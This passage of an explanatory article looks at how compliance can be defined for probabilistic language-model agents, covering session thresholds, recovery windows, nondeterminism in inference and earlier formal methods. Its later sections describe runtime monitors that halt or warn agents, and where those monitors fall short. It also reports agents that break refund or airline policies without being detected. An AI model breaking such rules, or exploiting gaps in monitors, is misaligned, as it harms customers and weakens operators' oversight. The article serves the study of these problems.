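# Defining compliance for stochastic AI systems: probability thresholds, tolerance and recovery after violations

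## Why can a language model not be held to "no violation on any run"?

A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do. Computer scientists usually say that ordinary software complies with its specification only if no run breaks a rule. Large language models, which power chatbots and AI agents, fit this definition poorly because they choose their words partly by chance. Researchers have therefore proposed definitions that include a probability. *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, a single-author preprint (Bhardwaj, 2026), proposes one called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, which requires that rules hold with probability at least p, within a tolerance δ, and that an agent that breaks a rule return to compliance within k steps.

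### Rules, runs and contracts

Suppose, for example, that an online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and pass a case to a human. The agent must never refund more than $200 without a supervisor's approval. Each reply or action by the agent is a step. A run, or trace, is the sequence of steps in one conversation, and a session is a run of fixed length T. Bhardwaj writes a run as an alternating list of states and actions, where a state includes the conversation so far, any tool results, and the part of the outside world that the agent can observe.

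The refund rule is a safety property, meaning that it requires that something bad never happens. One transcript is enough to show a violation, because once a $900 refund has gone out unapproved, nothing later in the conversation can undo the breach. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every customer who asks for a refund gets a decision. No finite transcript can show a violation of that, because the decision might still come. (Bhardwaj takes this taxonomy from a 1987 paper by Alpern and Schneider.) A useful specification needs both kinds of property, since an agent could obey the refund limit without helping any customers by turning down every request.

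A transcript can refute a promise that has a deadline. For example, a transcript that reaches the sixth reply without a decision refutes "Every refund request gets a decision within five replies." Bhardwaj calls this kind of promise bounded liveness. It is also called bounded response, and it can be checked like a safety property.

A contract lists such rules for the agent to follow while running, along with preconditions (such as the customer having logged in) and what happens after a breach. The idea comes from Bertrand Meyer's "Design by Contract" for conventional software components, and Bhardwaj applies it to agents. He distinguishes hard constraints, where a single violation breaches the contract, from soft constraints such as a professional tone, which the agent may break if it recovers in time.

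The strict definition, all-runs satisfaction, appears in his preprint as "deterministic contract satisfaction". An agent satisfies the contract if every run it can produce meets four conditions: the preconditions hold at the start, every state obeys the rules about states, every action obeys the rules about actions, and any breach of a soft constraint ends within k steps. As written, the recovery condition adds nothing, because the conditions on states and actions already forbid every breach, including soft ones.

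Bhardwaj calls "no violation on any run" a useful baseline but too stringent for agents built on language models, arguing that sampling makes even well-aligned agents commit occasional soft violations. The mechanics of sampling support a stronger claim that also covers hard constraints.

### How sampling rules out "never"

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

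probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ / temperature) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / temperature)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one. The operator sets the temperature. Lowering it concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

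Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, work through a toy case close to the shop's. Their refund-support agent has only four possible next tokens, each standing for a move it could make. (Real models would split such labels into several tokens, which doesn't affect the argument.)

| Next move | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
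|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Denying the request has by far the worst score, but the agent still does it about once in fifty draws at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the denial rarer than one in a thousand. Its probability stays above zero because the exponential of any finite number is positive.

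*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on how likely a model is to obey a rule. It defines the probability of a reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it. It treats a rule as a yes-or-no check on the finished reply. For a given prompt, the compliance probability P is the total probability of all replies that pass the check. For the model to obey the rule on every run, P must be exactly 1.

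A reply in which the shop's agent calls its refund tool with the amount 900 and no approval is a short string of ordinary tokens. Each token has a positive probability, so their product, the probability of the whole reply, is also positive, and P is below 1. The same is true for nearly any rule worth writing down, because a rule that no string of tokens could break would not constrain the model. Better training can greatly reduce the probability of the bad reply but cannot make it zero.

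That argument assumes that the software samples from the full distribution, but it often doesn't. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (a different p from the compliance threshold). Both give every other token a probability of zero. Rounding can also reduce extremely small probabilities to zero, so it is more accurate to say that *almost* every output has a positive probability. But truncation removes tokens by rank, whether or not they break the rule. The digit that turns a permitted $90 refund into a forbidden $900 one may rank quite high. Software that masks rule-breaking tokens, or blocks a forbidden action before it executes, can ensure that a violation never happens, but only for rules that a program can check.

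An engineer could fairly object to this definition because a breach with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ does not matter in practice. All-runs satisfaction fails both an agent that would almost never overspend and one that overspends every day, so it cannot help a shop choose between them.

The rates that matter in practice lie between those extremes, where they are easy to miss. If the agent breaks the refund rule in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no breach. At a million conversations a year, the shop should expect 100 breaches. It is also impossible to list every possible reply and check each one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of twenty tokens. Most of these are very improbable individually, but together they form the tail of the distribution. Wadhwa and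 colleagues point out that the violations that sampling seldom finds are in this tail.

### What a small failure rate does to a long session

An unlucky token usually changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent does next. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers with the status "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by only a few tokens, but they return different records, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on those records. The agent can also make a new error at each step.

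Let q be the probability that the agent obeys every rule at a given step, and suppose for now that the steps are independent. The probability of completing a session of T steps without a violation is then qᵀ. In Bhardwaj's example, q is 0.99 and T is 100, so the agent completes only about 37% of its sessions without a violation (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

| Compliance per step (q) | Clean session, 10 steps | Clean session, 100 steps | Clean session, 1,000 steps |
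|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

Each extra nine in the per-step rate buys roughly a tenfold longer session at the same level of reliability. Going in the other direction, a shop that wants 95% of its 100-step sessions to be free of breaches needs q to be about 0.9995, which is one breach in every 1,950 steps or so. For 99% of sessions it needs about one in 10,000. (These figures count every breach as final. Bhardwaj's lemma has a second half in which recovery slows the decay.)

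Independence is a strong assumption, however, and there is good reason to doubt it for agents. An agent that has misread the refund policy at step 3 will probably still be misreading it at step 30. The share of clean sessions depends heavily on how breaches are distributed, even when q is 0.99 for every step of a 100-step session. If the agent breaks a rule at every step in one session out of a hundred and never in the others, 99% of sessions are clean, and that share stays the same for longer sessions. If every session instead contains exactly one breach, at a random step, no session is clean.

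The per-step rate alone therefore allows a whole-session rate anywhere between 0 and 0.99, and the 0.366 from Bhardwaj's formula is one point in that range. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on agents that work in unreliable environments, includes a lemma stating that correlation changes the shape of the exponential decay but does not eliminate it. This can be true only of moderate correlation, because the fully clustered case just described has no decay. Bhardwaj's formula is best read as an indication of how quickly small failure rates can add up. Finding a particular agent's actual whole-session rate requires measuring whole sessions.

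### Sampling, arithmetic and inputs

Removing chance from the sampling does not guarantee repeatable output in a deployed system. Operators can set the temperature to zero, which in practice means that the software always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), or they can keep the sampling and fix the seed of the pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a sampled output is perfectly repeatable if the seed, the model, the input and the numerical conditions all stay the same. But the numerical conditions generally change in deployed systems, so the output can vary even without sampling.

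The standard account of this is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City", and they diverged further after that.

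The cause is that computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of terms for every token, so whatever determines their order can affect the result.

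Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the low-level routines (kernels) choose their order of addition according to the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was when the question arrived. With kernels that use the same order whatever the batch size, which Thinking Machines Lab calls batch-invariant, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. A popular alternative explanation is that the many parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable sequence. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes its wording as an example of an explanation that misses the main point. Running the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

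This matters because the top token sometimes leads by only a small margin. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while a run of the same question on a different hardware set-up gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word, and the rest of the reply changed too. They ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. In BF16, a widely used 16-bit format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. That is the most extreme figure in the paper, and the contest has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard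 deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, it was close to zero on both sets.

These effects may also matter above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the numerical differences as a shift in the model's token probabilities, which could affect behavior under ordinary sampling. If so, the compliance probability P differs slightly between a quiet server and a busy one.

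The largest source of variation is probably that the inputs change. Customers phrase the same complaint in different ways, the order database gets updated, a tool times out, the refund period ends, and the provider replaces the model with a newer version. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing. P, as defined above, describes a single prompt, so a claim about a deployed agent also needs a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues did this for requests wrapped in adversarial system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message). They call a prompt risky when its compliance probability falls below a chosen threshold, and they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for every model and task they tried. Because the contexts were designed to be adversarial, the result does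 not estimate how a model behaves with ordinary customers.

### A repeatable model repeats its mistakes

The numerical part of the problem is now largely a matter of engineering, and progress has been quick. The first deterministic version that Thinking Machines Lab tested took 55 seconds on a job that the standard software finished in 26, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast kernels, checks the resulting tokens afterwards and rolls back those that don't match. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a major open model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference, with what its developers call minimal overhead. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports batch-invariant serving at 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular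 serving engines. Batch-invariant kernels can still give different bits on different GPU designs, a problem that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to solve.

So suppose that all of this works and the shop runs a perfectly repeatable agent. Has it got "never" back?

With greedy decoding and fixed arithmetic, each complete input has exactly one output, so P is 0 or 1 for that input and the argument from positive probabilities no longer applies. The agent could then in principle follow the rule on all runs. But it would have to do so for every input, and there are as many possible inputs as there were possible outputs, so repeatability doesn't make this likely.

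An experiment by Xin and colleagues illustrates this, although it measured speed and accuracy rather than rule-following. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always with greedy decoding. Under the serving engine's standard settings, the wording of the reply changed with the load on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. In the engine's deterministic mode, the text never changed. Accuracy in that mode was 93.63%, against 93.71% to 94.01% under the standard settings, so the model got the same 84 problems wrong at every load.

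An agent can act consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared how consistently four models acted when given the same task repeatedly. More consistent behavior generally went with more correct answers, but on the hardest questions the relation reversed. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, automatic scoring marked 52 as incorrect. The paper estimates that about 70% of those 52 were genuine errors and the rest were scoring faults, so more than half of the consistent cases were still wrong. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested whether removing randomness from inference makes agents more reliable. It compared agents run at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference against the same agents under ordinary sampling. Two of the three agents became more reliable, and the third, built on Qwen, became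 less so.

For a shop with a refund limit, a repeatable breach might be worse than a random one. A sampled agent that exceeds the limit on a certain message one time in a thousand will usually get it right on the next attempt. A deterministic agent that exceeds it on that message does so for everyone who sends it, and a customer who discovers the wording can use it again. Repeatability does help with debugging, because the shop can replay the incident, find its cause and check that a fix works on that input. But even without random sampling, the shop doesn't know which messages customers will send, so it still needs to estimate the probability of a breach.

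### Two easy ways out

The shop could keep the all-runs standard by weakening its rule until the agent cannot break it. This is easier than writing a new definition of compliance, but the weaker rule would not prevent large unapproved refunds. One option is a vague rule, such as "The agent should avoid large unapproved refunds where practicable", which no transcript can contradict. Another is a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. "The system records every refund in the log" may well be true on all runs, but only because a few lines of ordinary code do the recording, and it would still be true if the agent refunded every customer in full. A less obvious option is to narrow the rule to something simple to guarantee. If the shop blocks any single refund above $200, it can guarantee that no run includes one, but the agent can still pay out $900 in five instalments of $180.

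The other is to keep the rule and report an average. If an agent complied at 99% of steps, the share of its sessions without a violation could be 99%, about 37%, or zero, as the arithmetic above showed. The shop's losses depend on that share.

Averages over tasks can also conceal large differences in reliability between tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested a low-cost model as an airline customer-service agent that had to follow a policy, running each task five times. The average success rate on a single trial was 29.6%, and the agent succeeded in all five trials on 8.0% of tasks. If every trial had been an independent draw at 29.6%, the qᵀ formula would have put that share at about 0.2%, so the agent must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. The paper also found that no tool returned an error when the agent violated the policy. An operator looking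 at a single run therefore could not tell whether it had succeeded, and had no signal to try again.

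## How did earlier fields define compliance for systems that sometimes fail?

The shop has to choose between a promise its agent cannot keep and an average that can hide bad sessions. Engineers faced versions of this problem long before language models, because networks lose messages, aircraft parts wear out and busy processors miss deadlines. Their definitions of compliance differ mainly in whether they set a probability or limit for a single request, a whole run, a moment in time or a string of misses.

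### A probability for each request

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for stating what a program must do. A CTL rule can require a property to hold on all the paths the program might take from a given state, or on at least one. In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson published a probabilistic version, PCTL, which replaces "all" and "some" with a probability threshold. Katoen's lecture notes, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, describe the new operator as the probabilistic counterpart of the two older ones. The formula P≥0.98 [φ] is true in a state if the paths from that state that satisfy φ have a total probability of at least 0.98. Otherwise it is false, so a system with a probability of 0.979 fails the requirement.

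Hansson and Jonsson's own example is a service that, after a request, has at least a 98% probability of arriving within two seconds. This is bounded response with a probability attached, and in current notation it reads:

AG (request → P≥0.98 [F≤2 service])

AG means "in every state that the system can reach", and F≤2 means "at some point within two time units". The system must be a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Suppose one step lasts a second and a waiting request has a 0.9 chance of completion in each second. The chance of service within two seconds is then 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the formula holds. If the chance per second is 0.85, the result is 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, and the formula fails. Hansson and Jonsson gave algorithms that check whether a formula holds for any finite chain, and the number of arithmetic operations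 grows only polynomially with the size of the chain and the formula.

The position of the probability operator determines what the formula guarantees. In the formula above, it is inside the "always", so each request has its own 98% chance. If a session contains 20 independent requests, the chance that all of them get service on time is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A guarantee about whole sessions needs the operator on the outside, where Bhardwaj puts it. His definition sets two conditions, and a session must meet each of them with probability at least p. The agent must never break a hard constraint, and whenever it breaks more than a share δ of its soft constraints, it must be back within that limit in k steps. He says that both conditions have natural counterparts in PCTL. That is right for the hard constraints, but his formula for the soft ones places "within k steps" directly inside "always",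 with no probability operator between the two, which PCTL's grammar doesn't allow. The formula belongs to PCTL*, a larger logic that tools can also check, though doing so generally takes more computation.

The need for a Markov chain is a more serious obstacle for the shop because its agent's state includes the whole conversation so far, and nobody can write down transition probabilities for every possible conversation. Bhardwaj therefore limits PCTL's checking methods to agents that a finite model can approximate.

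### Contracts with a success rate

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, had aircraft and car manufacturers in mind. These companies had begun to buy entire subsystems from suppliers, and they often discovered design errors only when they put the subsystems together. An assume-guarantee contract divides the responsibility. It consists of an assumption A about the component's environment and a guarantee G that the component must provide, each of them a set of runs. A component M satisfies the contract if

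M ∩ A ⊆ G

Every run of M that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee. This is all-runs satisfaction, except that runs in which the environment violates the assumption don't count as failures of the component.

The probabilistic version adds a probability distribution over some of the component's inputs. Other inputs can remain "non-deterministic", which means the contract gives no probabilities for them. M satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which M keeps its guarantee whatever the non-deterministic inputs are. A manufacturer can then give a supplier the distribution and ask for a part that meets the contract on 90% of runs.

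The words "whatever the non-deterministic inputs do" make this stricter than it may look. Suppose the shop knows how its customers' messages are distributed but doesn't know how often its order database will time out. The agent would break the refund rule in 5% of conversations if the database responds, and in a different, non-overlapping 7% if it times out. A conversation counts as a success only if the agent would handle it correctly whether or not the database times out, so the agent's level is 88%, lower than its success rate in either condition.

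All the randomness in this contract comes from the component's inputs, whereas a language model adds more by sampling. The contract can easily account for this by treating the sampler's random draws as another input with a known distribution. Obtaining a believable distribution of customers' messages is much harder.

In *Probabilistic contracts*, Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay (2011) extended the approach to cover both reliability and availability, and showed that standard verification methods can check whether a system satisfies such a contract. In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system completes a whole run without failing, and availability means the share of time that it is working. An agent that breaks a tone rule once in every 100-step session has 99% availability and zero reliability. Availability suits systems that fail and get repaired, but it does not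 separately limit how long each failure lasts. Over 1,000 steps, 99% availability permits ten one-step lapses or one ten-step lapse.

The stochastic contracts of Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, look similar but define satisfaction differently. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical equipment.) They keep the original condition, M ∩ A ⊆ G, and state explicitly that satisfaction itself is not probabilistic. The probability is in the basic statements that make up A and G, each of which concerns one moment t:

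P{μ(zₜ) ≤ 0} ≥ p

Here zₜ is the set of all the system's variables at time t, and μ is a function that is zero or negative when the requirement is met. Words such as "always" and "until" can connect these statements, but only outside the probability.

One of their examples is a building whose temperature should be comfortable with more than 80% confidence at any time of day. A building with an 81% chance of being comfortable at each of 24 hourly checks satisfies this contract. It could be comfortable all day on 81% of days, if the bad hours all fall on the same days, or on fewer than 1% of days, if the checks are independent. The definition therefore has the same gap as the per-step rates in the previous section.

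Li and colleagues had good reasons to keep the temporal words outside the probability. Some control methods require a measure of how uncertain a quantity is at a given time, and this placement turns design and verification into optimisation problems that off-the-shelf software can solve. They used this approach to design controllers for an aircraft's electrical power network. But a customer who receives one insulting reply in a long conversation will care little that each reply, taken alone, had a 95% chance of being polite.

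Their logic also has operators with time limits. A contract could therefore require that whenever the chance of a comfortable temperature falls below 80%, it must return to at least 80% within two hours. Here the probability recovers, while in Bhardwaj's definition the agent's behavior recovers in a particular run.

### Counting misses

Designers of real-time systems, in which each job has to finish by a deadline, found a way to tolerate failure without using probabilities. A video player can drop an occasional frame without anyone noticing, but if it drops ten in a row the picture freezes. In 1995 Hamdaoui and Ramanathan defined an (m, k)-firm deadline, which requires that at least m of any k consecutive jobs finish on time. (Here k is the length of the window, not the time allowed for recovery.) They used the definition to make a busy server give priority to the stream of jobs closest to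 breaking its requirement.

Bernat, Burns and Llamosí generalised this in 2001 to weakly hard constraints, which put precise limits on the pattern of met and missed deadlines. Such a constraint can set a minimum number of hits or a maximum number of misses, counted either within any window or in a row. The table applies three constraints to four sequences of ten jobs, where ✓ is a hit and ✗ a miss.

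| Pattern of misses | Ten jobs | At least 2 hits in any 3 jobs, or (2, 3)-firm | Never more than 2 misses in a row | 2 hits in a row somewhere in any 5 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | ✓✗✓✓✗✓✓✗✓✓ | met | met | met |
| Alternating | ✓✗✓✗✓✗✓✓✓✓ | broken | met | broken |
| A pair and a single | ✓✓✗✗✓✓✗✓✓✓ | broken | met | met |
| One block | ✓✓✓✓✗✗✗✓✓✓ | broken | broken | broken |

Every sequence has seven hits, so an average would not distinguish them. The alternating sequence breaks the (2, 3)-firm deadline because its second, third and fourth jobs include only one hit.

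Capping consecutive misses at k is equivalent to requiring recovery within k steps. For example, if an agent never breaks a rule at more than two consecutive steps, it complies again within two steps of each breach, and the reverse is also true. A run that ends during a violation needs separate treatment. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí used a limit on consecutive misses 25 years before Bhardwaj's preprint.

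A log of hits and misses is enough to check whether one run met a weakly hard constraint, so the shop could apply these constraints to its agent without a Markov chain. But it could not promise that the agent will always meet them. A real-time engineer can sometimes use worst-case running times to prove that no schedule produces three misses in a row. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking a tone rule at each step, independent of the other steps, it will break the rule three times in a row in about 8% of 100-step sessions, so the shop would still need to attach a probability to the constraint.

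### Returning to compliance and staying there

In 1974 Dijkstra defined a system as self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of steps from any starting state, however corrupted. Legitimate states lead only to other legitimate states, so a recovered system stays that way unless something disturbs it again.

His examples were rings of machines that must take turns. In a ring of three, for example, each machine might hold a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then wraps around. Each machine can read only its own counter and its left neighbor's, and the first machine's left neighbor is the third. The first machine has the turn when its counter equals its left neighbor's, and it moves by adding one to its counter. Either of the others has the turn when its counter differs from its left neighbor's, and it moves by copying that neighbor's value. A state is legitimate if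 exactly one machine has the turn.

Now suppose a fault leaves the counters at 2, 0, 2, so that all three machines have the turn at once. If the second machine moves first, the counters become 2, 2, 2, and only the first machine has the turn. Any other order of moves reaches a legitimate state in at most two moves. In every case, the turn then passes around the ring without any machine having to detect the fault.

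Self-stabilisation requires a system to recover in finite time but sets no specific deadline, and it assumes that faults stop long enough for the system to recover. A language model, however, can make a new error while correcting the last one. An agent that apologises for a rude reply may well be rude again in the next, so how long an agent's recovery lasts matters as well as how soon it happens.

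Chen and others gave both requirements a formal definition in 2022, using signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as the position of a drone. (Li and colleagues used a variant of the same logic.) For a rule φ that has just been broken, they require:

¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

This means that φ stays false until some moment within time α, then holds for at least time β. They call the first part recoverability and the second durability. They also measure how far a system beats or misses each limit. The two measurements can conflict. For example, after one breach, a system might comply again at the first step for only one step, and then again at the fourth step for ten steps. The first return is sooner and the second lasts longer, so the measure keeps both.

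When α and β are both two steps and the test is applied to each miss in the table, the sequence with spread-out misses passes, as does the one with a pair and a single miss. The sequence with a block of misses fails because it takes three steps to recover. The alternating sequence returns to compliance one step after every miss, so it would pass any test of recovery time alone, but it fails on durability.

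### Was the recovery window new?

Bhardwaj claims that, to his knowledge, k is the first limit on recovery time to be a "first-class parameter" in a definition of contract satisfaction. By contrast, he writes, Meyer's Design by Contract and runtime verification (checking a program against formal rules while it runs) treat a violation as a pass-or-fail event and do not account for recovery within a time limit.

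Bhardwaj's novelty claim goes too far for runtime verification. His survey of related work cites a 2011 paper by Bauer and others on monitors for timed temporal logic, in which a rule can require compliance to follow a violation by a deadline. The monitor's verdict is pass or fail, but the rule it checks includes the recovery. Immediately after the novelty claim, Bhardwaj writes his own soft condition with PCTL's "within k steps" operator. Hansson and Jonsson's example needs only a change of words to guarantee at least a 98% probability of compliance within two steps after a violation.

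The claim is narrower than that, though, since it concerns definitions of *contract satisfaction*. The table sets out what each earlier definition had.

| Definition | What the probability applies to | Time limit on recovery | Defines satisfaction of a contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTL response property, 1994 | Each request | Yes, if the "request" is a violation | No |
| Weakly hard constraints, 2001 | None | Yes, as a cap on misses in a row | No |
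| Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008 | Whole runs | Only if the author writes it into the guarantee | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | Each moment | Only if the author writes it into the guarantee | Yes |
| Chen and others, 2022 | None | Yes, as the parameter α, with β for durability | No |
| Bhardwaj, 2026 | Whole sessions | Yes, as the parameter k | Yes |

The 2008 probabilistic contracts come closest to Bhardwaj's requirement for soft constraints. Their guarantee can be any set of runs, including the set in which every lapse ends within k steps. With that guarantee and a probability level of p, the two requirements are almost identical. An engineer could have written this condition eighteen years before Bhardwaj, but would have had to think of adding the recovery deadline, because the definition did not require one.

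The claim's narrow wording seems to hold, at least against these predecessors, but it concerns presentation more than what a contract can express. Bhardwaj added the combination of hard constraints that allow no recovery, soft constraints with a tolerance and a deadline, and a threshold over the whole session, all for agents whose rules concern messages and tool calls. Making k a parameter has some practical value because the contract's writer must choose a number for it. He did not include a counterpart to Chen's β, so his definition sets a deadline for returning to compliance but no minimum time for staying compliant.

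The compact notation has already caused some confusion. In Bhardwaj's preprint, δ is the share of soft constraints that an agent may break at a step, and k is the deadline for recovery. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose to make agents safe with a chain of probabilistic contracts. They cite Bhardwaj's definition as related work, but describe it as a contract that holds with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps. That reading matches common usage elsewhere, since statisticians often write a confidence level as 1 − δ, and k is the window in an (m, k)-firm deadline. But if the shop's contract has ten soft rules and δ is 0.1, Bhardwaj's definition lets the agent break one of them at every step of every session and still comply, which a manager who took δ for a confidence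 level would not expect.

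## How do other recent definitions of compliance differ?

Bhardwaj's (p, δ, k)-satisfaction sets a probability threshold over whole sessions and gives an agent time to recover from minor breaches. Other researchers apply probabilities differently. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) presents a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that estimates at each step how likely an agent is to stay safe from then on. Bensalem and colleagues give a probability to each of three layers of checks. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a controller, then calculate whether the controller meets each requirement.

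Two other projects measure compliance without setting a threshold. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) scores a model on the share of a rulebook's obligations it meets. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts the runs in which an agent correctly handles links and tokens that expire.

| Proposal | What is random | What the threshold applies to | Does recovery count? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
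| Wang and Wei | Moves between a few simplified states | The chance of staying safe from the current state onwards | Only if the rule includes a deadline for it | A Markov chain learned from recorded runs |
| Bensalem and colleagues | The model's plan, the surroundings and the physical motion | Each layer, given that the earlier ones held (no value set) | No, though each layer needs a fallback | Estimated success rates for each layer |
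| Arya and colleagues | The environment's response to each action | Each requirement, over a whole run | Only if the requirement includes it | Calculation on a known model |
| Rhodes and Singer | Nothing explicitly | No threshold | No | A language model's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing explicitly | No threshold | No | An automatic check of three runs per task |

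### Stepping in before a violation

The shop could not use PCTL's checking methods because nobody can write down the probabilities for every possible conversation. Wang and Wei record what an agent does and learn a much smaller Markov chain from the recordings. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An engineer turns this rule into three yes-or-no questions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each possible combination of answers is a state of the chain.

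The transition probabilities come from counts. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, a probability of 16.85%. For household agents, the software also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that a move missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.

While the agent runs, the monitor estimates the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. For example, if θ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.86, the monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt that describes the rule, the current state and the risky transition. For rules with deadlines, the state must include a countdown, and a violation occurs if the countdown reaches zero without the required response. An engineer could use the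 same method to set a deadline for recovery.

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

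Halting at the strictest setting prevented most unsafe outcomes, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten. Warnings were a better compromise, but about 14% of outcomes were still unsafe, even though the monitor warned the agent whenever the predicted risk exceeded 10%. The threshold determines when the monitor intervenes but does not limit how often violations happen after a warning. If the chain were accurate, halting would keep the unsafe share at or below 1 − θ, because an agent whose risk was higher than that at the start would stop at once. Warnings do not guarantee this limit, because an agent may no longer behave as the chain predicts after reading one.

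They also tested it on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at θ = 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 15.84 seconds and a hundredth of a second before the violation, and the shortest was too late to be useful.

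Wang and Wei also prove that with enough recorded runs, the learned probability is close to the true one. To be within 0.1 with 95% confidence, they would need 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household tasks and 185 to 1,016 for driving. They used 30 per task or scenario, which they acknowledge was too few to certify the chains. The proof also assumes that the simplified states include everything that matters for the agent's future behavior. If the shop's chain has a state for "refund requested, no approval yet", an agent that has misread the refund policy and one that has understood it would both be in that state, and the monitor would give them the same risk.

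### Checks at three different times

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could be enough, however accurate its predictions, because some of the information arrives too late. Their running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water to residents who need it and leave them undisturbed during rest periods. A language model writes a plan, which passes through three layers:

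- The **user layer** checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms, handles the water delivery correctly and breaks no policy. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on, for example.
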